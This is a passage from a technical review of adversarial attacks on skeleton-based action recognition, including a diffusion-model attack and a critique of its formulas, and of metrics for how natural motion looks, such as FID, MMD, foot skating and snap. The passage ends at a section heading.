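Cao and colleagues connect each attack to a scenario. In the first, which they call man-in-the-middle manipulation, an attacker intercepts and alters the skeletons that a sensor sends to a cloud service. They designed ISAAC-K for this scenario. In their examples, the recogniser labels someone falling or sitting on the floor as "put the palms together" or "playing with phone/tablet", so carers might not receive an alert.

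An attacker with this much control could send a recording of someone sitting quietly. A subtle change makes more sense if someone may later compare the skeletons with other evidence, such as video of the fall. Even then, the attacker would need time to make a few dozen queries before passing on each clip.

In the second scenario, maneuvering manipulation, the attacker is the person being recorded, who deliberately moves differently. Someone who knows a camera is there might keep changing their leg position while doing something forbidden with their hands. Only the replacement version of ISAAC-N fits this case, because a person cannot make tiny corrections to chosen joints in every frame. The 20% average also comes from edited data, not from people performing the poses for a camera.

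*Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition* (2024) included recordings of people made with a Kinect v2. The attacker must first insert altered examples into the recogniser's training data. A rare trigger movement then makes the recogniser give the label the attacker wants.

### What the online viewers reported

Cao and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing service for three tests. They accepted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% and discarded answers given in under eight seconds.

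- **Choosing the label.** Viewers chose the label that best described each motion. The paper says 92.5% of them "could not choose the original label" for attacked motions, then concludes that the attack preserved the meaning. The sentence contradicts its own conclusion, so the researchers probably meant that 92.5% could.
- **Rating naturalness.** Viewers rated unaltered and attacked motions from 1 to 5. The difference was not statistically significant for ISAAC-K (p = 0.08) or ISAAC-N (p = 0.06). Both results are close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and failing to detect a difference does not prove that there is none.
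- **Finding the real motion.** Viewers saw an unaltered motion beside its attacked version and picked the real one. Only 32.19% were right, which Cao and colleagues take as evidence that viewers could not tell them apart.

The last result is hard to interpret. People who cannot tell two motions apart should be right about half the time, and 80 viewers who were guessing would very rarely score as low as 32%. The viewers may have noticed a difference and preferred the attacked version, or they may have misunderstood the question.

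All three datasets in the study were recorded with Kinect cameras, which introduce jitter that can hide an attack. The attacked and original motions may have received similar ratings partly because the originals did not look very natural either.

### Generating skeletons instead of altering them

Zalameda, Witherow and colleagues (2026) attacked a recogniser that identifies nine people by their walk, rather than one that recognises actions. Their paper, *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data*, is from a 2023 conference and appeared online in March 2026. Each clip has 13 joints and only three frames. They trained a GAN's generator to produce new skeletons that the recogniser gets wrong, instead of altering recordings. A second loss term keeps the generator's output close to that of an ordinary skeleton generator.

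The attack only slightly reduced the quality of generated skeletons. On a scale from 1 to 9, ordinary generated skeletons scored 4.35 and adversarial ones 4.10, but real skeletons scored 8.38. An identity recogniser, not human viewers, gave these scores, and three frames are too few to judge natural movement well. The main aim was defence, and adding the adversarial skeletons to the training data raised the baseline recogniser's ordinary accuracy from 66.5% to 71.5% and made it more resistant to five other attacks.

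The 2026 attack on action recognition by Chang and colleagues also relies on a generative model, and aims to avoid noise-like changes altogether. The attacks that came before it compare as follows:

| Attack | Access | What it changes | Naturalness constraint | Human test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone-length attack | Full access to the victim | One scale factor per bone | Limited length changes, original joint angles | None reported |
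| No-box attack | Unlabelled motions only | All joints | Displacement limit, motion gradient | None reported |
| TASAR | Surrogate and labelled data | All joints | Displacement limit | None reported |
| ISAAC-K | Victim's labels and a surrogate | 18 of 25 joints in 3D | Displacement limit, bone lengths, similar changes in neighbouring frames | 80 online viewers |
| ISAAC-N | None for replacement alone | Lower body | Ordinary human postures | Naturalness ratings in the same study |
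| Identity attack | Recogniser used in training the generator | Entire skeleton | Closeness to ordinary generated skeletons | None reported |

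## A distribution-based attack, 2026: using a diffusion model of human motion

Most earlier attacks relied on hand-written rules for natural motion, such as constant bone lengths or unchanged acceleration. CIASA's learned discriminator and Diao and colleagues' joint limits both apply to one frame at a time. Chang and colleagues instead guide their attack with a diffusion model trained on whole motions. The attack has no separate terms for bones, joint angles or acceleration, because a model that has learned how people move should account for all of them.

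### Why earlier attacks made the body shake

Chang and colleagues attribute the shaking to two faults in how earlier attacks search. The first comes from statistical learning theory, which distinguishes true risk from empirical risk:

$$R_{\text{true}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\ell(x)\right], \qquad R_{\text{emp}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i)$$

The true risk is the expected loss ℓ over all motions that the distribution p could produce. Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers calculate the empirical risk, the average loss over n recorded examples. With many examples, the two risks are usually close. An attack such as SMART measures its changes against a single source motion, so n is 1. Chang and colleagues argue that this leaves a large gap between the two risks and that the gap produces noise.

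They argue for this link but do not demonstrate it, since they calculate neither risk for any attack. They support the claim that optimising against one motion introduces noise by citing a 2008 book on statistical model selection, which predates research on adversarial examples in deep networks.

The analogy is also loose, because the gap matters when a model has to handle unseen data, whereas an attacker needs only one motion that fools one recogniser. The argument works better for naturalness. An attacker cannot tell from the source motion alone whether a slightly raised hand or a shaking one would look normal. In a large collection of waving motions, many hands would be slightly higher, but hardly any would shake.

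The second fault is that the victim's gradient, though it gives a short route to a wrong label, may lead off the motion manifold. Training teaches a recogniser to separate actions from one another but not which motions are possible, so its boundaries continue through regions that contain no real motions.

Earlier results support this second claim better. For example, when Wang and colleagues penalised only the size of the change, the attack bent the spine into a zigzag. Chang and colleagues also report that their motions are much smoother than those of four gradient-based attacks, but their method changes both the loss and the source of the gradient, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two faults. When they replaced the diffusion model with a variational autoencoder, another kind of generative model, the motions became far worse, so learning a distribution is not enough by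 itself.

Chang and colleagues therefore redefine the attacker's task as altering a motion so that it matches the quality of a whole set of natural motions, instead of keeping it close to one of them. No step of their attack measures this quality, so the diffusion model has to provide it.

### How a diffusion model learns to move

A diffusion model learns to generate data by removing noise. *Towards Modelling Skeletal Human Motions via Diffusion Models* (Chang, 2026), the doctoral thesis that also presents the attack, describes three parts: a forward process, a reverse process and sampling.

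The forward process gradually buries a real motion in random noise, often over 1,000 timesteps. A single formula gives the result at any timestep t:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here x₀ is the clean motion, ε is Gaussian noise, and α falls from almost 1 at the first timestep to almost 0 at the last. When α is 0.64, the noisy motion is 0.8 times the clean motion plus 0.6 times the noise. At early timesteps, the noise hides only fine details, such as a slight tremor. Later, only the broad shape of the movement is visible, and by the last timestep almost only noise remains.

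The reverse process uses a neural network trained to predict either the noise or the clean motion from a noisy motion and its timestep. Each prediction can be calculated from the other. Many clean motions could have produced the same noisy one, so the best prediction is an average of them, weighted by how likely each is. To predict well, the network has to learn how people usually move. For example, if a wrist trembles in the noisy motion, the tremble probably came from the noise, because real wrists rarely tremble.

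To sample a new motion, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each timestep. This is slow; a related model in Chang's thesis took about 20 seconds to generate one motion.

The predictions also reveal the score, which is the gradient of the log density, ∇ log p(x). It points from the current motion towards more probable ones. If an elbow bends further than elbows normally do in that pose, the score points towards a smaller bend. The score and the network's noise prediction, written with a hat, are closely related:

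$$\nabla \log p(x_t) \approx -\frac{\hat{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}$$

The minus sign is there because noise leads away from natural motions, while the score leads back towards them.

Finally, the network can take an action label y as an extra input, so that it learns what waves look like separately from kicks. Bayes' theorem splits the score for a given label into two parts:

$$\nabla \log p(x \mid y) = \nabla \log p(x) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x)$$

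The first part points towards natural motions of any kind. The second is the gradient of a classifier, and points towards motions that are easier to recognise as y. A diffusion model that accepts labels therefore contains an implicit recogniser, even though nobody trained it to recognise actions.

Chang and colleagues train an existing design, the Human Motion Diffusion Model, on the datasets they attack. An attacker using the same method would need labelled motions covering the actions the victim model recognises, as well as the model's outputs.

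### The attack, step by step

The attack starts with a copy of the source motion and a wrong label, which it picks at random and keeps throughout. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Pick a timestep t at random.
2. Add noise to both the source motion and the altered copy, up to timestep t + 1.
3. Remove one step of noise from each. The diffusion model receives the true label with the source and the wrong label with the copy.
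4. Build a latent, an intermediate representation, for each motion from the result.
5. Subtract the source's latent from the copy's, and use the difference to change the copy.
6. Show the copy to the victim, and stop if the label is no longer the true one.

Any wrong label ends the attack. The label chosen at the start only provides a direction, so the attack is untargeted.

Step 3 produces a posterior mean, the average position of the slightly less noisy motion given what the model knows. Koo, Park and Sung (2023), in *Posterior Distillation Sampling*, a method for editing images and 3D scenes, write it as a weighted sum:

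$$\mu_t = \gamma_t\,\hat{x}_0 + \delta_t\,x_{t+1}$$

Here x̂₀ is the model's guess at the clean motion. Chang and colleagues chose a single step to keep the change in each round small. For example, if α is 0.641 at timestep t and 0.640 at t + 1, the weights are about 0.003 on the guess and 0.996 on the noisy motion.

Their latent κ adds this mean to a noised sample of the same motion at timestep t:

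$$\kappa_t = \mu_t + x_t$$

They define the loss as half the squared distance between the two latents, averaged over timesteps and noise:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\|\kappa_t^{\text{adv}} - \kappa_t^{\text{src}}\|_2^2\right]$$

The gradient of this loss with respect to the copy's latent is the difference between the latents, the quantity in step 5. The attack applies it directly to the joint positions. An exact gradient would also account for how the latent changes as the joints move, which would require working backwards through the diffusion model. Koo and colleagues take a similar shortcut.

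### What pushes the joints

Chang and colleagues expand the difference between the latents into terms for distance, density and labels:

$$\psi\,(x^{\text{adv}} - x^{\text{src}}) + \chi\left[\nabla \log p(x_t^{\text{adv}}) - \nabla \log p(x_t^{\text{src}}) + \nabla \log p(y^{\text{adv}} \mid x_t^{\text{adv}}) - \nabla \log p(y^{\text{src}} \mid x_t^{\text{src}})\right]$$

The weight ψ is √α and χ is 1 − α, both taken at timestep t + 1. Chang and colleagues give each term a role:

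- **Distance.** The first term should keep the altered motion near its source, as in earlier attacks.
- **Density.** The next two compare how probable motions become around each of the two motions, whatever the action. They should keep the altered motion among natural ones.
- **Labels.** The last two compare the pull of the wrong label on the altered motion with the pull of the true label on the source.

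In the first round, the altered motion is still identical to the source, so if both receive the same noise, the distance and density terms are zero and only the label terms remain. These push the motion towards the wrong action and away from the true one, according to the diffusion model's implicit classifier. The attack avoids the victim's gradient, as Chang and colleagues say, but it still follows another classifier's gradient. In this respect it resembles a transfer attack whose surrogate also models natural motion.

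The density terms begin to matter once the joints have moved. If the label terms make a wrist tremble, the score of the altered motion points back towards a steady wrist. The source's score contains no such correction, so subtracting that score leaves the correction in place. At late timesteps, the added noise hides a small tremor, so only rounds with an early timestep can correct it, while those with a late timestep act on the overall movement.

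The noised sample in the latent is harder to justify. Chang and colleagues call it a regularisation of the distribution, in contrast to earlier comparisons between one motion and another. But if the two motions share the same noise, the noise cancels:

$$x_t^{\text{adv}} - x_t^{\text{src}} = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(x^{\text{adv}} - x^{\text{src}})$$

If the two motions receive the same noise, it cancels, leaving the difference between their joint positions multiplied by a constant. If they receive different noise, the leftover noise goes directly into the joint positions. Koo and colleagues state that their two inputs share the same noise, but Chang and colleagues do not say whether theirs do.

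The weights in the expansion don't match the latent either. With shared noise and α falling from 0.641 to 0.640, the definition of κ gives a weight of about 1.60 on distance and 0.0016 on the scores. The printed formulas give 0.80 and 0.36, the weights that would result from comparing the model's guesses at the two clean motions, each multiplied by √α, instead of taking one small step. Implementing the definition would therefore produce a different attack from implementing the expansion. This could affect the results, because Chang and colleagues report that using the clean guess as the latent produced less smooth motions.

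### What the model counts as natural

The diffusion model processes the whole sequence at once, so it should assign a low density to motions with faults that BASAR's rules miss, such as shuffled frames or a hand inside the chest.

However, a probable motion is not quite the same as a natural one. A limp is natural but uncommon, and a model trained on few limps may correct one as if it were an error. Noisy training data causes the opposite problem. A model trained on Kinect recordings can learn jitter as part of normal motion, and would then be unlikely to remove it from an attack. Chang and colleagues suggest that future models should separate the movement from the recording noise.

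The thesis lists other weaknesses of working through a latent. Fine details can disappear, movements can become too smooth or too alike, and errors in the latent can grow when it is converted back into joints. In their journal paper, Chang and colleagues say the attack does not compromise motion quality, but in the thesis Chang accepts an inherent trade-off between fooling the recogniser and preserving that quality.

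### Errors in the printed algorithm

The algorithm in the journal paper can't work as printed. Its loop continues while the victim's predicted label differs from the true label, so the attack would stop when it fails and continue when it succeeds. The condition is almost certainly reversed, since the attack is meant to end once the predicted label changes. The algorithm also sets a maximum number of rounds but never increases the counter. A programmer could easily spot and fix both errors.

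The direction of the update is a more serious problem. Chang and colleagues say that the attack minimises its loss, which normally means subtracting the gradient, but the algorithm adds it. Neither adding nor subtracting gives every term its stated role, because the distance and the scores have the same sign in the formula. Adding the gradient pushes the motion towards the wrong label but also away from the source, and subtracting it does the reverse.

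A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose a motion is a single number. Motions with the true label cluster around 0 and motions with the wrong label around 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. The victim changes its answer at 5, and the source motion is at 0. With the printed weights, shared noise and α fixed at 0.64, the altered motion moves as follows:

| Round | Add the gradient, as printed | Subtract the gradient, to minimise the loss | Subtract the distance, add the scores |
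|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.9 | −2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 7.2 | −4.3 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 13.8 | −5.0 | 2.6 |

Adding the gradient changes the label in the second round, but by the third the motion has overshot the whole cluster of wrong-label motions. The distance term grows with every step, so only the stopping rule keeps the result near its source. Subtracting the gradient never changes the label and makes the motion less like the wrong action than it was at the start. In the last column, each term has its intended role, but the terms balance at 2.6, short of the victim's boundary. To cross it, an attack of this kind would have to give the scores more weight.

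The method by Koo and colleagues may explain how the conflict arose. They also compare a source and an edited version under two descriptions, such as a photo of a man and the same man raising his arms. But they subtract the posterior mean from the noised sample, where Chang and colleagues add the two. Koo and colleagues then divide by the size of the random step, which recovers the noise that would have led from one timestep to the next. They expand their gradient into a distance term and a difference between noise predictions. *Rethinking Score Distilling Sampling for 3D Editing and Generation* (2025) similarly separates a term that preserves the source's identity from one that steers the edit.

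Noise predictions point in the opposite direction to scores, so subtracting the gradient in a formula of that form with positive weights pulls the result towards both the source and the new description. Koo and colleagues illustrated this with points from two classes. Their method stopped near the boundary between the classes, while two older methods moved the points much further. An attacker would want to stop in almost the same place, just beyond the boundary. Chang and colleagues do not cite Koo and colleagues, so the resemblance may come from earlier research on diffusion latents that both papers cite.

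The printed update would keep growing and ruin the motions, so the experiments probably used a different one. In one test, Chang and colleagues ran the attack without using the victim model until the end, and the motions were still smoother on average than those from rival attacks. The thesis, dated March 2026, has the same loop condition and the same plus sign, so the errors did not first appear in the journal version.

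How the attack in the experiments worked can only be confirmed from the released code, which the paper links to. The main uncertainties are the sign and weight of each term, whether the two motions share their noise, and the step size, since the printed algorithm applies the full difference in every round. Until these are clear, the reported results are stronger evidence for the program Chang and colleagues ran than for the formulas they use to explain it.

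### Earlier generative attacks on images

Researchers had already used generative models to attack image classifiers. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) dropped the requirement to stay near an existing picture and counted any image as adversarial if people and the classifier disagreed about what it showed. A new stop sign with an unusual font could qualify, even if no one had photographed a similar sign.

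Song and colleagues found such images by training a GAN to generate pictures of a chosen class, then searching its inputs for ones that produced pictures the victim misclassified. The first part of their loss raised the victim's confidence in the wrong class. The second kept the search near a random starting point, so that it did not return the same picture every time. The third used another classifier to keep the picture recognisable as its true class.

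To check the results, Song and colleagues had five online workers label each picture and took the majority label. On handwritten digits, they attacked two classifiers that had mathematical guarantees against small changes. The guarantees limited ordinary attacks of a set size to success rates of at most 35.0% and 5.8%. The generated digits had success rates of 86.6% and 88.8%. This does not contradict the guarantees, because the generated digits were not small changes to existing pictures.

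Every generated digit in this test fooled the classifier by design, so an attack failed only when people did not recognise the intended digit. When that digit was 1, only 48.3% and 57.3% of attacks succeeded. A generator can therefore fool the classifier with an image that no longer shows what it should.

Later attacks replaced the GAN with a diffusion model. In *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the latent of an existing diffusion model instead of changing pixels directly. *AdvDiffuser* (2023) describes a method that alters the model's predicted image during denoising to make a particular classifier misclassify it. The method works with or without a reference image. It changes the most important regions of the image less than the rest, much as BASAR avoids changing the spine.

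Chang and colleagues argue that earlier diffusion attacks still depend heavily on a classifier to find the change, whereas theirs takes its direction from the diffusion model. Their attack also removes only one step of noise in each round, while some image attacks run the whole denoising process.

The attacks also differ in the label they use. Song and colleagues gave their generator the true class, so that it would draw, for example, a 7 that the victim would misread. Chang and colleagues give their diffusion model a wrong action, which pulls a wave towards, say, a kick. Only the distance term and early stopping can keep the motion a wave, and the update as printed applies the distance term in the wrong direction.

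## How naturalness is scored: from distance to the source motion to muscle-based smoothness

Separate scores are needed to show that the diffusion attack keeps motions natural. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no widely accepted score fully reflected how realistic a skeletal motion looks. Researchers have used many scores, but each misses some visible faults or penalises some natural movement.

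### Distance from the source motion

The earliest scores are paired, meaning that they compare an adversarial motion with its own source. Zheng and colleagues reported the l2 norm along with changes in bone length, joint angle and kinetic energy. Diao and colleagues used four averages in their BASAR paper:

$$l=\frac{1}{nN}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\|x^{(j)}-x'^{(j)}\|_2, \qquad \Delta a=\frac{1}{nON}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\|\ddot x^{(j)}-\ddot x'^{(j)}\|_2$$

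$$\Delta\alpha=\frac{1}{nON}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\|\ddot\theta^{(j)}-\ddot\theta'^{(j)}\|_2, \qquad \frac{\Delta B}{B}=\frac{1}{KN}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{B_i^{(j)}-B_i'^{(j)}}{B_i^{(j)}}$$

Here N is the number of attacked motions, each with n frames, O joints and K bones. The scores cover joint positions x, accelerations, the angular accelerations of the joint angles θ, and bone lengths B. A prime marks the adversarial version.

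The position score l does not account for timing. Suppose someone waves, swinging a hand 30 cm to either side once a second. If the wave starts a tenth of a second late, it is just as natural, but the hand is up to 18.5 cm from its position in the source motion. The wrist that shakes by 1 cm on alternate frames looks much less natural, even though it stays much closer to its source.

The acceleration score Δa correctly rates the late wave as more natural than the shaking wrist. The late wave's acceleration differs from its source by at most 7.3 m/s², compared with 36 m/s² for the shaking wrist. But Δa still penalises the late wave, although nothing is wrong with it, because a paired score measures change from the source. Such a score can be perfect only for the source motion or for a change it ignores. Δa, for example, ignores moving the whole body 30 cm to the left.

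Paired scores, which compare an attacked motion with its source, are better suited to measuring imperceptibility than naturalness. Chang and colleagues argue that natural motions are sparsely distributed among all possible joint positions, so most motions close to a natural one are unnatural. Motions can also look natural while being far from their sources, as BASAR's did in its attacks on SGN.

The joint-angle score has a fault of its own. It is the same upper bound that Zheng and colleagues used to limit their attack:

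$$J=\frac{d_1+d_2}{b_{12}}+\frac{d_2+d_3}{b_{23}}$$

The three joints move by distances d₁, d₂ and d₃, and the bones between them have lengths b₁₂ and b₂₃. If a whole arm with bones of 30 cm and 25 cm shifts by 1 cm without bending, the elbow angle stays the same, but the bound on its change is 0.147 radians, or 8.4 degrees. The kinetic-energy score has the opposite weakness. It depends on speed and not direction, so it stays the same when a hand moves the wrong way at the right speed.

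In the bone-length formula, a bone that grows by 10% cancels one that shrinks by 10%. Diao and colleagues must have calculated something else, because they reported average changes far above 100% for Boundary Attack, and a bone cannot shrink by more than 100%. They presumably averaged the absolute changes. Even then, the average over all the bones can stay low when one shin is badly stretched.

### Comparing one set with another

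Distributional scores compare a set of adversarial motions with a set of real ones, without matching each motion to its source. Chang and colleagues use two such scores, both computed on acceleration.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) comes from image generation and takes its name from Inception, an image classifier that supplied the features for the original version. It describes each set by the mean μ of its features and their covariance Σ, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together:

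$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_a\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_a-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_a)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscripts r and a stand for real and adversarial. With only one feature, the formula becomes the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the acceleration of real hands averages zero, with a standard deviation of 3 m/s². Adding the 36 m/s² tremor leaves the average at zero but raises the standard deviation to about 36, so the FID is about 1,100.

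A single clip doesn't contain enough data for this comparison. If each clip yields one list of features, one clip has a mean but no spread. If each frame yields a list, there is a spread, but it covers only one action, so an unaltered clip of someone waving would get a poor FID because it contains no kicks or jumps.

A good result for the set doesn't guarantee that each motion in it is good. In the hand example, suppose half the adversarial motions are frozen and the other half have a standard deviation of 4.2 m/s². Together they have a standard deviation of 3 m/s², the same as the real motions, so the FID is almost zero.

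The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect differences beyond the mean and covariance. It relies on a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two items are:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(r,r')]+\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,a)]$$

The formula adds the average similarity between two real items to the average similarity between two adversarial items, then subtracts twice the average similarity between a real item and an adversarial one. If the two sets have the same distribution, the terms cancel. A Gaussian kernel, which assigns lower similarity to items that are further apart, would detect the frozen half of the example.

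What MMD can detect depends heavily on the kernel. With the simplest kernel, the product of the two values, MMD compares only the means, so it would not detect a tremor, whose average acceleration is zero. The kernel inception distance, a related measure, uses a polynomial kernel, according to the survey *Motion Generation* (2025). Chang and colleagues do not name their kernel or the exact features behind their FID, so other researchers cannot safely compare their own values with these. *A Benchmark for Spatially Grounded Gesture Generation* (2026), for instance, takes its features from a trained motion encoder, which puts the distance on a different scale.

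Neither score measures imperceptibility. In a dataset with equal numbers of waves and kicks, an attacker could replace every wave with a recorded kick and every kick with a recorded wave. The original and altered sets would contain the same kinds of motion, so both scores would be close to perfect, but anyone who knew the original motion would notice the change at once.

The set of real motions also has to be clean. Chang and colleagues say that FID and MMD cannot reflect the noise that rival attacks add to NTU60, because its recordings are already so noisy.

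### Bones, feet and frequencies

An intrinsic score needs only the adversarial motion. Chang and colleagues report the variation in bone length between frames but print no formula for it. A simple version averages the change in each bone's length b from one frame to the next:

$$V=\frac{1}{K(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}|b_{i,t+1}-b_{i,t}|$$

This measure needs no source motion, but it does not detect a bone that stays at the wrong length. The bone-length attack by Tanaka and colleagues could make one leg 20% longer than the other and barely change V. Slow changes also count for little. In a 64-frame clip, a shin that steadily grows by 5 cm scores less than half as badly as one that alternates between 1 mm too long and 1 mm too short from frame to frame.

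Foot skating occurs when a foot slides along the floor while it should be planted. Chang and colleagues base their score on the consistency between a foot's speed and its height, again without a formula. One common approach is to count the share of frames in which a foot is close to the floor but moving:

$$F=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{t : h_t<h_0 \ \text{and}\ v_t>v_0\}$$

Here h is the foot's height, v its horizontal speed, and h₀ and v₀ are thresholds. *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* (2026) treats a foot as in contact with the floor when at least two of three points on it are within 3 cm of the floor and moving slower than 0.10 m/s. A foot that shakes 1 cm forwards and backwards on alternate frames moves at 0.6 m/s, well above the speed threshold, so the shaking would be easy to detect.

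A body that floats 10 cm above the floor gets no penalty for foot sliding, so *Video Models are Excellent Motion Models* (2026) advises reading the foot-sliding score alongside an estimate of how often the feet touch the ground. Real people also slide their feet when they dance or shuffle, so sliding is not always unnatural. Calculating the score also requires the floor's position, so Chang and colleagues could not report it for HDM05, where preprocessing had fixed the hips in place.

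The power spectral density shows how much of a movement occurs at each frequency f:

$$P(f)=\frac{1}{n}\left|\sum_{t=1}^{n}x_t\,e^{-2\pi i f t\Delta t}\right|^2$$

A recording at 30 frames per second can show frequencies up to 15 Hz, which is where the alternate-frame tremor appears. The sway from the earlier example appears at 1 Hz. Chang and colleagues plot the average curve for each attack beside the curve for real motions, because a reader can't tell from a spectrum alone how much power at 10 Hz is normal.

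The power spectrum does not capture the order of events. A recording of someone falling has the same power at every frequency when played backwards, even though the reversed motion is unnatural.

### From muscles to snap

Chang and colleagues wanted a score for naturalness that did not depend on a source motion, and they looked to muscles for it. Their argument is that muscles produce all human movement, and that physiology limits how muscles activate, which makes activation rise and fall smoothly. People spend their lives watching bodies that move this way, so they should notice one that does not. For the claim about activation, Chang and colleagues cite research on reaching and on human locomotion. Their score, which they call physiological naturalness, averages snap, the fourth derivative of joint position J, over a clip of length T:

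$$\text{naturalness}=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T\frac{d^4J(t)}{dt^4}\,dt$$

A lower score is supposed to mean a more natural motion.

They do not explain why smooth activation should mean low snap rather than, say, low jerk. One possible reason is that a muscle takes time to turn a nerve signal into force, which produces acceleration. If the muscle behaves like a second-order filter, a standard simplification, working back from acceleration to activation takes two more derivatives, which leads to snap.

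The link between the smoothness score and muscle activity is loose at best. The score is computed only from joint positions, without recordings or simulations of muscles. Two opposing muscles can tense hard without producing any movement. Gravity and the floor also affect how the body moves. For example, a landing foot stops abruptly because it hits the floor.

Measures of smoothness based on derivatives are much older. The minimum-jerk model, from research on arm movements in the 1980s, predicts that a reaching hand will follow the path with the smallest total squared jerk:

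$$C=\frac{1}{2}\int_0^T\left\|\frac{d^3x}{dt^3}\right\|^2dt$$

For a reach of length D that starts and ends at rest, the solution is

$$x(t)=D\,(10\tau^3-15\tau^4+6\tau^5), \qquad \tau=t/T$$

The hand speeds up gradually, moves fastest halfway and slows down again. This is a model of simple reaching, but a person who jumps or claps has aims other than smoothness.

Raw jerk also depends heavily on how fast and how far someone moves. *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation* uses a version that corrects for both, the log dimensionless jerk:

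$$\mathrm{LDLJ}=-\ln\left(\frac{T^5}{L^2}\int_0^T\left(\frac{d^3p}{dt^3}\right)^2dt\right)$$

Here p is position and L is the length of the path, and higher values mean smoother movement. A minimum-jerk reach scores −ln 720, or about −6.6, regardless of its distance or duration. The paper then subtracts the score of the generated motion from that of a real one. A difference far from zero in either direction is bad, so a generated motion can be penalised for being too smooth.

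Spectral arc length avoids high derivatives. It takes the frequency spectrum of a movement's speed, V(ω), scales it so that it starts at 1, and measures the length of the resulting curve up to a cut-off frequency ω_c:

$$\mathrm{SAL}=-\int_0^{\omega_c}\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{\omega_c}\right)^2+\left(\frac{d\hat V}{d\omega}\right)^2}\,d\omega, \qquad \hat V(\omega)=\frac{V(\omega)}{V(0)}$$

A smooth reaching movement has a simple frequency spectrum with a short curve. Stops and starts add bumps to the spectrum, which lengthen the curve. The frequency cut-off excludes high-frequency noise, but a cut-off below 15 Hz could also exclude the tremor an attack introduces.

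### Testing the snap score

The snap formula cannot work as printed. Integrating the fourth derivative gives back the third, so the score reduces to

$$\frac{J'''(T)-J'''(0)}{T}$$

which is the change in jerk between the start and end of the clip, divided by its length. Everything in between drops out. When a wrist shakes on alternate frames, its snap switches between large positive and large negative values, and over an even number of frames the average is exactly zero. The result can also be negative, and because a joint has three coordinates, it is a list of numbers and not a single score.

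The smoothness term that Liu and colleagues printed for CIASA has the same fault. By contrast, *Before the Body Moves* (2026), which concerns humanoid robots, first takes the magnitude of the jerk in each frame and then reports the mean and the peak. The equivalent for snap would be

$$\frac{1}{n-4}\sum_{t=3}^{n-2}\frac{\|x_{t+2}-4x_{t+1}+6x_t-4x_{t-1}+x_{t-2}\|_2}{\Delta t^4}$$

Chang and colleagues probably computed something like this, because their scores are all positive and much higher for the attacks that visibly shake the body. Without their code, we can't tell whether they averaged magnitudes or squares, how they combined the joints, or what units they used.

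With magnitudes, the score is extremely sensitive to tremors. In the 1 cm example, the shaking wrist has a snap of about 130,000 m/s⁴, while the smoothly swaying one peaks at 16 m/s⁴. The ratio is more than 8,000, compared with about 90 for acceleration. But other movements, natural and unnatural, also produce revealing values:

| Movement of one joint, 30 frames per second | Peak snap (m/s⁴) | Average snap (m/s⁴) |
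|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 cm sway, once a second | 16 | 10 |
| 30 cm minimum-jerk reach in 1 second | 108 | 54 |
| The same reach in half a second | 1,730 | 860 |
| Foot moving at 2 m/s that stops within one frame | 108,000 | 3,600 over 64 frames |
| Random error of 1 mm in one coordinate | Varies | 5,400 |
| 1 cm shake on alternate frames | 130,000 | 130,000 |

The values for the sway and the reaches come from the exact curves, and the rest from differences between frames.

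A motionless body gets a perfect score, and so does a frozen figure that glides across the room at a steady speed. If lower is always better, an attack can improve its score by flattening natural movement, the over-smoothing that Chang's thesis warns about. Reporting the snap of the source motions alongside that of the attacked motions would reveal this flattening.

Fast movements get worse snap scores than slow ones. Halving the time of a reach multiplies its snap by 16, although its log dimensionless jerk stays the same. The stamping foot briefly reaches almost the same snap as the shaking wrist. Averaged over 64 frames, that one stamp scores about as badly as a 0.3 mm tremor lasting the whole clip. *Video Models are Excellent Motion Models* likewise warns that jerk can rise because of an artefact or because the action is energetic. *A Benchmark for Spatially Grounded Gesture Generation*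 states that smoothness alone does not imply naturalness.

Sensor noise may be the most serious problem. A 1 mm error that varies independently from frame to frame adds 100 times as much average snap as the one-second reach contains. At 120 frames per second, the same error would add 256 times as much snap as that, while the snap of the reach itself would hardly change. Filtering the data would lower the score without any change in how the person moved. *HumanScore* (2026) rejects a jerk-based score because it is sensitive to sampling rate, filtering and noise. The paper instead checks whether joints exceed biomechanical limits on angular acceleration, so a fast kick within human ability should pass.

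Noise may also explain why the snap score barely differs between the attacks on NTU60, where all five that Chang and colleagues tested scored between 396 and 413. On the cleaner 100STYLE, the snap score can show differences that the distributional scores don't. When Chang and colleagues used the diffusion model's estimate of the clean motion as the latent, the snap score rose from 16 to 57, while the FID rose by only 2% and the MMD stayed the same.

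Chang and colleagues describe the score as aligned with human perception, but they derive it from an argument about muscles rather than fitting it to viewers' ratings. *PP-Motion* (2025) tests a learned score against both human judgements and a physical measure obtained by having a simulated body imitate each motion.

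## What the distribution-based attack achieved: success and motion quality compared

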